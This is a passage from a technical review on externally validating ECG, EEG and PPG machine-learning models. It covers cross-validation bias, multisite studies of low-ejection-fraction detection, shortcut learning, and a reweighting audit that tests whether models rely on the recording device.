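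The hand-designed features ranked fourth on PPG, ahead of four of the seven foundation models. PaPaGei, the only foundation model built specifically for PPG, ranked seventh. With ECG alone, the hand-designed features had the highest average AUROC for the diagnoses, 0.75, compared with 0.73 for the best foundation model. A simple comparison is therefore still needed even when a model has been trained on a large collection of recordings.

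These were bedside recordings from an emergency department, where patients mostly lie or sit still. They provide little evidence about whether a foundation model would stay accurate on a moving wrist or on another company's watch. To test this, a developer would need recordings of the same diagnoses from several devices and would need to report the age-and-sex baseline separately for each device.

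## Validating an ECG model at hospitals it has not seen

Developers had little chance to estimate from the Chagas training data how a model would do at a new site. Detecting a weak left ventricle is easier to study, because any large hospital has patients with and without one. The left ventricle pumps blood to the body, and its ejection fraction is the share of its blood that leaves with each beat. Cardiologists usually consider 50% or more normal and 40% or less low. A low ejection fraction may cause no symptoms at first, but early treatment can slow the decline. Confirming it usually takes an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart, which is more expensive and harder to get than an ECG. In 2019, a Mayo Clinic group reported that a neural network could detect a low ejection fraction from the ECG alone with an AUROC of 0.93. Several groups have since tested such networks at other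 hospitals.

### Estimating performance at a new hospital from existing data

A developer with data from several sources can use leave-source-out cross-validation to estimate a model's performance elsewhere before approaching an outside hospital. The developer trains a model on all the sources but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each source. K-fold cross-validation, the usual method, follows the same procedure but mixes all the recordings and divides them into K equal parts instead of separating them by source.

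Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, compared the two kinds of cross-validation on 103,438 ECGs from five sources (three in China, one in the United States and one mainly in Germany). The models predicted which of 17 labels, such as atrial fibrillation, applied to each ECG. The researchers set one source aside as the new hospital and ran both kinds of cross-validation on the other four. They then trained a final model on all four and tested it on the fifth. They repeated the whole procedure with each source set aside in turn.

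The error of an estimate is the cross-validation AUROC minus the AUROC at the new source. The mean error over the five sources measures bias, and a positive mean indicates that the estimates were too high on average. The standard deviation (SD) measures how much the error varies between sources. The root mean square error, √(mean² + SD²), combines the two. The figures below use the AUROC averaged over the labels.

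| Model | K-fold: mean error | SD | Combined | Leave-source-out: mean error | SD | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual network | 0.112 | 0.113 | 0.159 | −0.006 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| Transformer | 0.040 | 0.026 | 0.048 | −0.030 | 0.034 | 0.045 |
| Logistic regression | 0.047 | 0.041 | 0.062 | 0.001 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 0.068 | 0.033 | 0.076 | 0.004 | 0.026 | 0.026 |

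K-fold cross-validation overestimated every model's performance, and pooling sources didn't reduce the error. Its estimates were too high by an average of 0.055 across the four models when they were trained on one source at a time, and by 0.067 when they were trained on four pooled sources. Each random part contains recordings from all the training sources, so the models are never tested on an unfamiliar one.

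Leave-source-out estimates had almost no bias on average, but they usually varied more. For the residual network, an estimate for one hospital could easily be wrong by 0.1 in either direction. Five sources are also too few to measure the bias precisely, and the standard error of the mean for this network is about 0.06. Developers should report the result for every held-out source, because the range is more informative than the average. The transformer's small negative bias is in the expected direction, since its cross-validation models learned from three sources and the final model from four. This bias could be larger with only two or three hospitals.

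The sources differed in their diagnoses as well as their signals. A network identified the source of 96.9% of the ECGs from the recording, age and sex. Another network, given only the diagnoses, identified the source of 62.5%, compared with 42.4% for always guessing the largest source. One Chinese hospital used a different coding system, so Leinonen and colleagues had to translate its labels and use a statistical model to fill in one of them. Some of the lost performance may therefore come from differences in labelling.

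Plagwitz, Vogelsang and colleagues, in *The Necessity of Multiple Data Sources for ECG-Based Machine Learning Models*, reduced some of these differences by using three public collections with the same sampling rate and recording length, and matching the patients by age and sex as closely as possible. Networks still did worse on the collections they had not trained on, with balanced accuracy falling by 0.04 for atrial fibrillation and by 0.08 for recognising the patient's sex. Hospitals don't differ in how they define a patient's sex, so labelling habits are unlikely to explain the larger drop. Differences in the recordings or the populations still could.

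### The same network trained at four hospitals

Yagi, Goto and colleagues (2022), in *Importance of external validation and subgroup analysis of artificial intelligence*, trained the same network design separately at four hospitals to detect an ejection fraction below 40%. The hospitals were Brigham and Women's Hospital and Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston, the University of California San Francisco, and Keio University Hospital in Japan. Together they supplied 221,846 ECGs, each recorded within 14 days of an echocardiogram. The researchers tested every model at all four hospitals and reported these AUROCs for two of the models.

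| Trained at | Tested at Brigham | Mass General | San Francisco | Keio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brigham | 0.913 (internal) | 0.905 | 0.910 | 0.915 |
| Keio | 0.856 | 0.849 | 0.877 | 0.914 (internal) |

The two models look equally good on internal tests. At Massachusetts General, each model's threshold was set to find 80% of the patients with a low ejection fraction. Of the people flagged by the Brigham model, 41% had the condition, compared with 27% for the Keio model. Finding the same number of patients there with the Keio model would take about 50% more echocardiograms.

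The Brigham model did as well on Keio's recordings as on Brigham's, so Keio's recordings were not unusually difficult. It also did as well on them as the Keio model did. If the Keio model had gained much from a cue that existed only at Keio, it would probably have beaten the Brigham model on Keio's patients. But the Keio model was trained on fewer recordings (Keio supplied 30,836 ECGs and Brigham 75,033), which could have cancelled out such a gain.

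Yagi and colleagues could not identify the cause. They suspected that ECG manufacturers process the signal differently, for example when they reduce noise, but could not test this because they had no hospital with machines from several manufacturers. An external validation should include such a hospital if possible, because otherwise a difference in results between machines could be due to differences between the hospitals.

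### Designing the test in advance

*Multisite, External Validation of an AI-Enabled ECG Algorithm* (Carter, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial version of the Mayo Clinic network for a submission to the FDA, which later cleared that version. The study is a useful example to follow because the researchers made most of the important choices before they saw any results.

The researchers chose four health systems outside Mayo Clinic, in Boston, New York, South Dakota and Utah, to represent the US population and include groups that studies often miss. South Dakota supplied most of the 716 American Indian or Alaska Native patients. Each site had to be able to export digital ECGs. The researchers also reviewed how each site measured ejection fraction, accepting only one method and ruling out estimates by eye. Each patient contributed one ECG and had an echocardiogram within 30 days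 of it. The researchers excluded ECGs from patients whose pacemaker was controlling the heartbeat because the network had not been trained on such ECGs, so the results don't apply to those patients.

The researchers also fixed the software version and the threshold beforehand. Choosing the threshold that works best on the new data leads to reported performance that no hospital could have obtained on its first day using the model.

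The precision of a sensitivity estimate depends mainly on how many patients have the condition, and the precision of a specificity estimate depends mainly on how many don't. The researchers expected sensitivity to be about 85% and needed 617 patients with a low ejection fraction to have a 90% chance of showing that it was above 80%. Finding that many would take 6,170 patients if 10% had the condition and 12,340 if only 5% did. They collected 16,000 records because they also expected some ECGs to be unusable. The software would pass only if the lower bounds of the 95% confidence intervals for both sensitivity and specificity were above 80%.

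The model passed validation on 13,960 usable ECGs, of which 1,096 came from patients with an ejection fraction of 40% or less. Sensitivity was 84.5% (82.2% to 86.6%), specificity 83.6% (82.9% to 84.2%), and AUROC 0.92. Sensitivity and specificity both exceeded 80% at every site.

These results exclude 2,040 ECGs that failed the software's quality checks, including 1,719 from machines with an incompatible filter setting. If each site supplied 4,000 records, as planned, the New York site lost about a third of its ECGs and the Boston site less than 1%. When Carter and colleagues counted every rejected ECG as a wrong answer, sensitivity fell to 76.5% and specificity to 72.7%, both below the 80% target. This calculation is deliberately harsh, because the doctor at least knows when a rejected ECG has produced no result. But a hospital that uses the incompatible filter setting would get little benefit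 from a sensitivity of 84.5% on other hospitals' recordings.

The study found no difference in performance between ECG manufacturers. Three sites used General Electric machines and one used Philips, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the manufacturer from that of the hospital. The researchers also note that they had few Philips models to test.

They compared the subgroups by diagnostic odds ratio, which combines sensitivity and specificity into one number. The ratio was 43.4 for patients in their fifties, 25.8 for those under 40 and 16.3 for those aged 80 or older. Researchers should also report sensitivity and specificity separately, because the ratio can stay the same when one falls and the other rises. In this study, the software missed more cases among younger patients and raised more false alarms among older ones.

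Anumana, which sells the software, paid for the study. Mayo Clinic, which ran it, licenses the technology to Anumana and may profit from it. The investigators were therefore not independent of the product, even though the hospitals were new to the algorithm.

Other external results are broadly similar. The meta-analysis *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Electrocardiography for the Detection of Heart Diseases* pooled five external validations with 101,875 patients, including the one by Carter and colleagues. Sensitivity was 86% and specificity was 79%. However, the models that reach external validation may not be typical. According to the review *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction*, an independent group could externally validate only 4 of 51 published models.

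### Running a simple model on the same patients

An AUROC can fall because the new patients are harder to classify or because the network handles the new recordings badly. A much simpler model can help separate these explanations. In *Simple models vs. deep learning in detecting low ejection fraction* (2024), Hughes, Somani and colleagues trained several models at Stanford to detect an ejection fraction below 35%. One was a neural network with 159,153 parameters that read the whole waveform. Another was a linear model with six parameters that used only the heart rate and four standard measurements of the waves, such as the width of the QRS complex. The researchers then tested the models at Columbia University's hospital in New York and in the UK Biobank.

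| Model | Stanford | Columbia | UK Biobank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network on the waveform | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Decision trees on five measurements | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Linear model on five measurements | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Height of the T wave in one lead | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

Hughes and colleagues concluded that simpler models transfer better between sites. The evidence for this comes from the UK Biobank, where the network lost about 0.2 and the linear model lost 0.03. Only 96 people there had a low ejection fraction, but the gap is probably too large to be due to chance. The Columbia results don't support the conclusion, because both models lost 0.06 there and the network still performed much better.

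The UK Biobank differs from Stanford in that its volunteers are mostly healthy and its ejection fractions come from magnetic resonance scans instead of ultrasound. Either difference should have lowered the simple models' scores too, so the problem is more likely something in the waveform that affects the network but not the five measurements. The researchers suspected the machines' signal processing but found no difference when they inspected the recordings. They had also tried eight ways of preparing the outside signals and reported the best result. The manufacturer alone can't be the reason, because Columbia and the UK Biobank both used General Electric machines.

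This comparison makes case mix and labelling less likely explanations for the failure, and it takes very little work. It doesn't prove that the network had learned a shortcut at Stanford, because a network that uses only real signs of heart disease can also fail if a filter changes the shape of those signs. In Ikurumi's Chagas experiment, too, the simpler classifier transferred better than the waveform network.

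### Finding the reason for a drop

A model can do worse at a new hospital for several reasons at once. The table lists six, starting with the easiest to check.

| Possible cause | Typical pattern | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | The share of flagged people who are sick changes, while sensitivity and specificity hold | Recalculate that share at the original prevalence |
| Threshold | Sensitivity and specificity move in opposite directions, while the AUROC holds | Choose a new threshold on some of the new patients and test it on the others |
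| Label definition | Many errors lie close to the diagnostic cut-off | Apply the original definition, and have the same experts re-measure a sample from both sites |
| Case mix | The overall score falls, but scores within each severity level or subgroup hold | Reweight the original results to the new mix, and run a simple model on the same patients |
| Signal quality or processing | Errors and rejected recordings are concentrated in certain machines or settings | Retest on clean recordings only, and apply the new site's filter to the original recordings |
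| Shortcut | A drop remains after the other checks | Change only the suspected cue and see whether the model's decisions change |

*External validation of a deep learning electrocardiogram algorithm to detect ventricular dysfunction* (Attia, Tseng and colleagues, 2021) tested the original Mayo Clinic network on 4,277 adults from the general population of two Russian cities. The network found 7 of the 26 people with an ejection fraction of 35% or less, a sensitivity of 26.9%, compared with 86.3% at Mayo Clinic.

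Most of this fall came from the threshold. The network flags people whose score is at least 0.256. When the researchers lowered this to 0.0163, the network found 22 of the 26 patients, a sensitivity of 84.6%, but specificity fell to 64.2%. They chose the new threshold using the same 26 patients, so it would probably perform somewhat worse in other people.

Low prevalence explains another poor result. With the lower threshold, only 1.4% of the people flagged had the condition. If *p* is the prevalence, this share is

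sensitivity × *p* / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

In Russia, the prevalence was 0.6%. At a prevalence of 8%, close to Mayo Clinic's, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of 17%. A positive result would be about 12 times as likely to be right, even though the network would be no better at telling sick people from healthy ones.

Neither explanation accounts for the fall in AUROC from 0.93 to 0.82. The 0.82 is based on only 26 cases and has a 95% confidence interval of 0.75 to 0.90, so the true drop could be small. The Russian ECG machines filtered the signal differently, the participants were healthier than Mayo Clinic's patients, and two ways of calculating ejection fraction from the ultrasound scans agreed poorly with each other. Attia and colleagues tried different recording lengths and ejection fraction measurements, and neither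 seemed to matter much. The study did not test for a shortcut and can't show which of these differences lowered the AUROC.

The threshold can also fail in a particular group of patients. In *Validating ECG-Based Artificial Intelligence Models for Cardiomyopathy Detection in Obstetric Patients*, one of two models had an AUROC of 0.925 but found only 64.1% of the patients with a low ejection fraction. An AUROC that high suggests a lower threshold would find many more of them without greatly increasing false alarms.

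A model's measured sensitivity and specificity can depend heavily on how the label is defined. Judging by the counts Carter and colleagues published, the software flagged about half of the 924 patients with an ejection fraction between 40% and 50%, whom the study counted as healthy. If another hospital defined anything below 50% as low, the same outputs for the same patients would give a sensitivity of 69% instead of 84.5%, and a specificity of 86% instead of 83.6%.

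The severity of patients' disease also affects sensitivity. The software flagged 92% of the patients with an ejection fraction of 30% or less and about 77% of those between 30% and 40%, and the two groups were almost equal in size. At a clinic where only one in five patients with a low ejection fraction was in the more severe group, the expected sensitivity would be 0.2 × 92% + 0.8 × 77%, or 80%. A measured sensitivity of 80% there would therefore give a developer no reason to suspect a problem with the recordings.

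A model's performance also depends on patients' other heart conditions. Yagi and colleagues' Brigham model had an AUROC of 0.913 overall, but 0.856 in patients with atrial fibrillation and 0.791 in those with left bundle branch block, a conduction fault that widens the QRS complex. All four of their models showed a similar pattern. A hospital with many such patients should expect a lower score even if it uses the same ECG machines that recorded the training data.

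The last two rows of the table are easy to confuse. If a new filter lowers the score, the model may have relied on the old filter's effect on the signal as a sign of disease, which is a shortcut. Or the new filter may have distorted a real sign, as the real-time filter in Buendía-Fuentes and colleagues' experiment did when it shifted the ST segment. Testing the model on refiltered recordings shows that the filter affects the score, but to tell a shortcut from distortion, a developer also has to check whether the old filter was correlated with the diagnosis in the training data.

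### When the new hospital shares the shortcut

A shortcut that also works at the new hospital, like the chest tube in the collapsed-lung example, may not cause the drop in performance that all these checks start from. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) make this argument with chest X-rays in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They copied the design of several published COVID-19 detectors, whose positive and negative images came from different places. The 408 positive images came from an online collection, largely of figures in scientific papers, and the 112,120 negative ones came from the NIH. A second dataset had a less obvious version of the same problem, because all its images came from the Valencia region of Spain, but the negative ones came from one hospital and the positive ones from several hospitals and a later period.

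The researchers trained networks on each dataset and tested them on the other. Both sets of networks performed well internally but much worse externally, and those trained on the first dataset lost half of their predictive performance. Simpler models had the same problem, so network size didn't explain the drop. Differences in labelling didn't explain it either, since the drop persisted when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.

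The network's output depended on cues outside the lungs. For example, the letters that mark the left or right side of an X-ray had a different style in the positive and negative images. Swapping these letters between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. The position of the patient's shoulders also affected the output.

The letters help explain the drop, but the shoulders matter more for external validation because patients with and without COVID-19 differed in position in a similar way in both datasets. A network could therefore use this difference in the United States and still benefit from it in Spain. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets. If either is correlated with the diagnosis in both places, it can also raise the external score.

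DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19, which goes further than their evidence. They showed that shared cues existed and that the networks responded to at least one of them, but didn't measure how much of the remaining external score came from these cues. Their narrower conclusion, that a good external score doesn't rule out a shortcut, is well supported.

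The same could happen with ECGs. Hospitals in different countries may all record their sickest patients in bed and healthier ones in a clinic. They also give similar drugs to patients with known heart failure, and some of these drugs change the ECG. A network that detects the drug would do well at all these hospitals but would be of little use for finding undiagnosed heart failure.

Test hospitals should therefore differ in how they work as well as where they are. A useful test site might record all its patients on the same machines, or screen people before any treatment. Developers can also report results separately for patients without a previous diagnosis. When Carter and colleagues did this, their software discriminated better in patients with no history of heart failure than in those with one. This is somewhat reassuring, because that result would be unlikely if the software relied mainly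 on the effects of treatment.

### Estimating the drop without outside data

Many developers have no outside data at all. Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, propose a way to estimate external performance from the training source alone. They shuffle the contents of every recording, such as the pixels of an X-ray or the time points in each lead of an ECG. A doctor can no longer read the result, so they assume that anything a model can still learn from it is mostly a trace of how the hospital collected the data. They then train a second model on the shuffled recordings and calculate

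estimated external AUROC = normal internal AUROC − shuffled internal AUROC + 0.5

If the shuffled model does no better than chance, the estimate equals the internal AUROC. The better it does, the lower the estimate.

The researchers tried this on 13 datasets of X-rays, CT scans, ECGs, lung sounds and hospital discharge notes. On average, the internal AUROC was 0.87, the estimate was 0.64 and the true external AUROC was 0.68, so the estimate was too low by 0.04 and the internal AUROC was too high by about 0.20.

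The ECG result was much worse than this average. A network trained on PTB-XL to recognise conduction faults and hypertrophy (thickened heart muscle) had an internal AUROC of 0.90. The shuffled version reached 0.88, so the estimate was 0.90 − 0.88 + 0.5, or 0.52. On 157 patients from a Russian hospital, the real AUROC was 0.70, so the estimate was 0.18 too low and the internal score was 0.20 too high. No other estimate was off by more than 0.06.

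A likely reason is that shuffling an ECG changes the order of its voltages but not their values. Thickened heart muscle often produces larger voltages, so a model can still detect some real disease in the shuffled signal. The shuffled model scored 0.60 on shuffled recordings from the Russian hospital, the highest of any dataset in the study. This fits the explanation, because a model that had learned only local traces should have scored about 0.5.

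Shuffling also destroys several of the cues that matter most in ECGs, because mains hum, the notch left by a filter and the empty band left by a low sampling rate all depend on the order of the samples. The method could miss a shortcut based on any of these, and it could also treat a real sign of disease as a shortcut. Shuffling preserves the number of padding zeros and the size of the smallest voltage step, so the method may still help to detect shortcuts based on those two features.

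The formula may also subtract too much. It subtracts everything that a model trained on shuffled ECGs can learn, as if the model trained on normal ECGs had relied on all of it. But the two models are trained separately, and normal ECGs contain heartbeat shapes that shuffled ones lack, so the model trained on them may rely much less on the distribution of voltages.

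## Testing whether the model uses the recording conditions

A particular model's decisions may not depend on the recording device, even when the device is associated with a disease and a network can identify it. Testing this requires changing the device, or its association with the diagnosis, while keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the model's decisions change.

### Why decodability is a poor guide to reliance

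Researchers usually measure decodability with a probe, a small classifier that predicts a fact such as the device or the patient's age from a network's internal representation. *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing* (2022) compared medical models from which a probe could predict age about equally well, with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years. Performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of patients' age among models trained on balanced data and 47% among those trained on biased data, so the probe's accuracy did not distinguish the two groups.

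*ICON decomposition* (2026) warns that a probe can give high importance to a fact that the model doesn't use as a shortcut. One reason is that many facts about a patient are related to the disease. If older people are more likely to have the disease, a probe can partly predict age from the representation of a network that detects only the disease.

A good score on recordings from another source doesn't establish whether the model uses the recording conditions either. In *PhysioTRACE*, Mussabayeva, Aimoldin and colleagues (2026) compared the two measurements on EEGs from three experiments and ECGs from three PTB-XL sites. They expressed decodability in bits, where zero means the probe did no better than predictions based on the overall frequency of each source. These are some of their results.

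| Network | Source information (bits) | AUROC at other sources |
|---|---|---|
| EEG, trained on the task | 0.485 | 0.816 |
| EEG, trained to fill in hidden parts of the signal | 0.917 | 0.628 |
| EEG, CBraMod foundation model | 0.966 | 0.547 |
| ECG, trained on the task | 0.034 | 0.894 |
| ECG, trained to fill in hidden parts of the signal | 0.007 | 0.706 |
| ECG, MERL foundation model | 0.342 | 0.874 |

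The networks with the most source information transferred worst in the EEG data, whereas the network with the least transferred worst in the ECG data. Mussabayeva and colleagues conclude that the relation changes sign between datasets, but the reversal in the ECG data depends on a single network, which was trained to fill in hidden parts of the signal. Without it, the ECG networks with little site information transferred slightly better than the foundation models. The safer conclusion is that the amount of source information and how well a network transfers do not reliably predict each other, and that neither shows what information a model uses.

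### Reversing the link between device and diagnosis

Mussabayeva and colleagues designed an audit that directly tests whether a model's decisions depend on the recording conditions. It applies to a frozen encoder, a network with fixed weights that turns each recording into a list of numbers called an embedding. A small classifier, called the head, turns the embedding into a score for the diagnosis.

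The auditor trains two heads on the same embeddings. The exposed head learns from data in which the device is associated with the diagnosis. The control head learns from the same data, weighted to remove that association. The auditor then freezes both heads and tests them on held-out recordings.

During testing, the recordings and their labels stay the same, and only the weight of each recording changes. For a recording with diagnosis *y* and device *u*, the weight is

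ω = π(*y*, *u*) / p(*y*, *u*)

Here p is the actual share of test recordings with that diagnosis and device, and π is the share the auditor wants. Suppose the test set has 100 recordings.

| | Actual number | Number wanted after reversal | Weight of each recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device A, normal | 40 | 10 | 0.25 |
| Device A, abnormal | 10 | 40 | 4 |
| Device B, normal | 10 | 40 | 4 |
| Device B, abnormal | 40 | 10 | 0.25 |

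Normal recordings from device A make up 0.40 of the data and should make up 0.10 after weighting, so each gets a weight of 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25. The weights add up to 100, and each device and each diagnosis still has a total of 50, so the weighting changes only how devices and diagnoses are paired.

The auditor calculates the weighted AUROC by weighting each pair of one abnormal and one normal recording by the product of their weights. A rule that labels everything from device B abnormal has an AUROC of 0.80 on the original data and 0.20 after the reversal. A head that uses only the heart's signal, equally well in all four groups, has the same AUROC both times.

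Real devices rarely supply equal numbers of recordings, so swapping the counts would usually change the totals. Mussabayeva and colleagues instead keep the totals and invert the odds ratio, which is the odds of an abnormal recording on one device divided by the odds on the other. In the example, the odds ratio changes from 16 to 1/16.

A head's drop, D, is its AUROC under the original link minus its AUROC under the reversed one. The audit's main result is the excess vulnerability:

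G = D(exposed head) − D(control head)

The control matters because the four groups may differ in more than their labels. The reversal counts each of the ten abnormal patients on device A four times, so if those patients have mild disease, almost any head will do worse. Subtracting the control head's drop removes this shared effect.

### Removing the cue and checking the cost

If G is too small to matter, or its confidence interval includes zero, the researchers conclude that the model does not rely on the recording conditions. For ECGs, they set the smallest meaningful G at 0.01. If they find reliance, they next look for the part of the embedding that causes it.

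When the same recording exists in several versions, for instance with different EEG references, the auditor averages the differences between the versions' embeddings. Without such versions, the auditor subtracts the average embedding for each diagnosis and trains a classifier to predict the device from what remains. The direction that best separates the devices is then the one to remove. Subtracting the diagnosis averages first is a precaution against removing signs of disease along with signs of the device. The removal itself is

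T(*h*) = *h* − W⁺UUᵀW(*h* − μ)

Here *h* is the embedding, μ is an average, and U contains the directions to remove. W rescales the embedding so that it varies equally in every direction, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. After this step, every recording has the same value along the chosen directions, and the rest of the embedding is unchanged. The auditor does not retrain the heads.

Removing any part of an embedding might lower G by chance, so the auditor also removes random sets of directions that account for the same share of the variation, ten sets per encoder for EEGs and 100 for ECGs. Removing the chosen directions must lower G by more than removing any of the random sets does, and it must leave ordinary performance nearly intact. The researchers set the largest acceptable loss in AUROC beforehand, at 0.02 for EEGs and 0.01 for ECGs, and the whole 95% confidence interval for the loss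 had to stay within that limit. The verdict is reliance with a certified remedy if both conditions hold, and reliance with the remedy refused otherwise.

### A planted cue in EEG

Mussabayeva and colleagues tested whether the audit could find a known shortcut by adding one to a public collection of normal and abnormal EEGs. They made three versions of each recording, each with a different reference: the average of all channels, the electrode at the top of the head, or the linked ears. The person, brain activity and diagnosis were therefore identical in all three versions.

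In the exposed head's training data, the paper's settings made 90% of the examples with one reference abnormal, compared with 30% for the other two. Each of the three references was used as the cue in turn. These are the average results on 185 held-out recordings for five encoders trained both to detect abnormality and to reconstruct the signal.

| Head | AUROC, original link | No link | Reversed link | Decisions that changed with the reference |
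|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.774 | 0.774 | 0.774 | 13.8% |
| Exposed | 0.836 | 0.732 | 0.611 | 44.5% |
| Exposed, after removal | 0.771 | 0.771 | 0.771 | 15.3% |

G fell from 0.225 to 0.001 after the removal. For encoders trained only to detect abnormality, it fell from 0.197 to about zero. The random removals left G almost unchanged, and ordinary AUROC barely moved, so the remedy passed the audit for both kinds of encoder.

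For example, the exposed head gave one normal recording a 76% probability of being abnormal with the average reference, which was the planted cue in that run. It gave the same recording probabilities of 14% and 19% with the other two references. The control head gave between 32% and 36% for all three versions.

According to the paper, a model can pass the usual transfer tests and still have a shortcut like this. The experiment supports that only indirectly. Its transfer tests used separate heads, each trained on recordings with a single reference, so those heads could not learn the planted cue. The results show that a head can be bad even when its encoder is good, which is still a useful warning for anyone buying a foundation model because of its transfer scores.

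### Real devices in ECG

The same researchers then applied the audit to PTB-XL without planting anything in the data. At one site, two devices had recorded 8,888 ECGs. On one device, 82% of the ECGs were normal, compared with 29% on the other. The researchers tested two foundation models, ECGFounder and CLEF-Small. As a check, they also tested ECGFounder on two devices at another site where diagnosis and device were almost unrelated.

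| | ECGFounder | CLEF-Small | ECGFounder, weakly linked devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of a device probe among people with the same label | 0.96 | 0.90 | – |
| G before removal | 0.023 | 0.060 | 0.00007 |
| G after removal | 0.002 | 0.022 | – |
| Change in ordinary AUROC | −0.004 | −0.039 | – |
| Verdict | Reliance, remedy certified | Reliance, remedy refused | No reliance |

The recording device was easier to decode from ECGFounder, but the head on CLEF-Small relied on it more. A buyer who used probing to find the model that relied less on the device would have wrongly chosen CLEF-Small.

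For CLEF-Small, the direction that carried information about the device also carried information about the diagnosis. Removing it lowered AUROC by 0.039 and overcorrected the head, which then performed better with the link reversed (0.847) than with the original link (0.805). The refusal of this change is one of the paper's most useful results, because a developer who looked only at G would have seen a 63% improvement and might have adopted the change.

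G may understate reliance because subtracting the control head's drop hides any reliance that the two heads share. When the link was reversed, ECGFounder's exposed head fell from 0.943 to 0.878, but its control head also fell, from 0.936 to 0.895. Removing the device direction eliminated the control head's drop too, so that head had apparently also used the direction, although its training data contained no link between device and diagnosis. The direction may contain signs of severity, or the head may have used the device to interpret other features.

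### How much of the device effect comes from the device

Mussabayeva and colleagues trained a head on age, sex and recording year, without any ECG, to check whether the two devices had recorded different patients. Its G was 0.061, about the same as CLEF-Small's and well above ECGFounder's. The link that the audit reversed was therefore largely between diagnosis and the type of patient or recording period. An ECG network can pick up age and sex even if the signal contains no trace of the device.

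The researchers also restricted the comparison to years that both devices covered. ECGFounder's G was then 0.014, only 0.004 above that of the age, sex and year head. CLEF-Small's G was 0.050, which is 0.040 above the head's, so patient age, sex and year explain much less of its reliance in this comparison. This still doesn't prove that CLEF-Small detects hardware, because departments and severity may also differ between the devices.

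The recording years in these data are only approximate. Wagner, Strodthoff and colleagues (2020) explain in *PTB-XL, a large publicly available electrocardiography dataset* that they shifted all of a patient's dates by a random amount to protect privacy. The year-matched group runs to 1999, although the recordings ended in June 1996, so matching on the published year can't fully remove differences between periods.

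The labels may also depend on the device. ECG machines generated 31.2% of the initial reports, and the share rose towards the end of the collection. If one machine's software labeled more recordings normal, a network could predict the label better by recognizing the machine, even among equally healthy people. On ECGs that a person had validated, ECGFounder's G was 0.002 and CLEF-Small's was 0.006, both below the audit's threshold. These results fit that explanation, but the evidence is weak because the subset has 3,147 ECGs and the smallest group in any test had only seven.

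These results change what counts as a remedy. Removing a trace of the machine should do little harm to the model's performance in a new hospital, but removing age-related information could make the model worse everywhere, since older people do have more abnormal ECGs.

The audit can test only cues that somebody recorded, and it requires data for every combination of device and diagnosis. If a hospital has no healthy patients on one of its machines, reweighting cannot make up for their absence. Large weights also reduce precision. In the least favorable of the five ECG tests, the reversed data gave only as much precision as 756 equally weighted recordings.

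The removal is linear, so a more flexible head might recover the cue. The EEG experiment used one small network architecture and split the data by recording, so the same person may appear in both the training and test data. The verdict also applies to heads that the auditor trained, whereas a commercial product has its own head. An outside tester who has a product's scores, the diagnoses and the devices can still reweight the recordings and calculate D. But without the embeddings, the tester can't train a matching control head, so a drop could reflect which patients received more weight.

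### Changing one recording at a time

A simpler test is to process the same recording differently and run the model again. A developer might apply another hospital's filter to an ECG, convert it to another sampling rate, or change an EEG's reference. The model's diagnosis should stay the same because the patient's condition hasn't changed.

The share of decisions that change should be compared with the share for a control. In the planted EEG experiment, 13.8% of the control head's decisions changed with the reference even though the reference had never predicted the diagnosis, probably because many scores lay near the threshold. The direction of the change is more informative than the count. A shortcut should push scores towards the diagnosis that went with that setting in training, as the average reference did for the normal recording above. Ordinary sensitivity to processing need not push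 scores in that direction.

It also helps to change one setting at a time, so that the developer can tell which one mattered. *Same Brain, Different Prediction* (2026) breaks EEG processing into separate steps and measures how each one affects the predictions. It cites earlier work by Kessler and colleagues in which choices of filter, reference and artifact correction reversed the ranking of models.

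*IKrNet* (2025) compared ECG models that detect a drug's effect on the heart, testing them at eight sampling rates between 150 and 500 samples a second. The lowest rates remove part of the medical signal, so a drop in performance there could be due to lost information. A drop between 425 and 500 would be harder to explain that way.

Developers should also find out a file's original sampling rate. Wagner and colleagues report that the 500-hertz files in PTB-XL, a German dataset, were originally sampled at 400 hertz, the same rate as the Brazilian Chagas recordings. A model is therefore less likely to distinguish the two datasets by an empty band above 200 hertz than the file rates suggest.

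Some changes to a recording can't be reversed. A developer can filter an unfiltered recording but can't restore what a filter has removed, so it may be possible to convert one hospital's recordings to the other's settings but not the reverse.

Tests of this kind have become common for EEG models, and they also show that a good score on one measure does not guarantee a good score on another. *RobustSeiz* (2026) altered recordings for four seizure detectors and found that accuracy on clean recordings did not predict which detectors would be most robust. *Representational and Functional Robustness to Electrode Montages in EEG Foundation Models* (2026) varied the number of electrodes for four foundation models and found that models with stable internal representations did not consistently make stable decisions. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested six foundation models on ten datasets, altering the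 recordings only after training.

All of these tests measure how fragile a model is, but a model can be fragile without using a shortcut. The alterations can also be unrealistic. *RobustSeiz*, for example, used artificial disturbances whose settings were based on expert knowledge rather than on measured artifacts.

### Feeding the model noise

The most drastic alteration is to replace the entire recording with random numbers. If the model does just as well, it isn't using the signal. This happened in research on turning EEG into text.

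Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, tested a 2022 design by Wang and Ji, and variants of it, on EEG recordings of people reading film reviews and Wikipedia articles. The design connects an EEG network to a language model already trained to generate text. The researchers trained some versions on real EEG and others on random numbers, then tested each version on both. The results below are for the original language model, BART, and are given as BLEU-1 scores, which are roughly the percentage of generated words that match the correct sentence.

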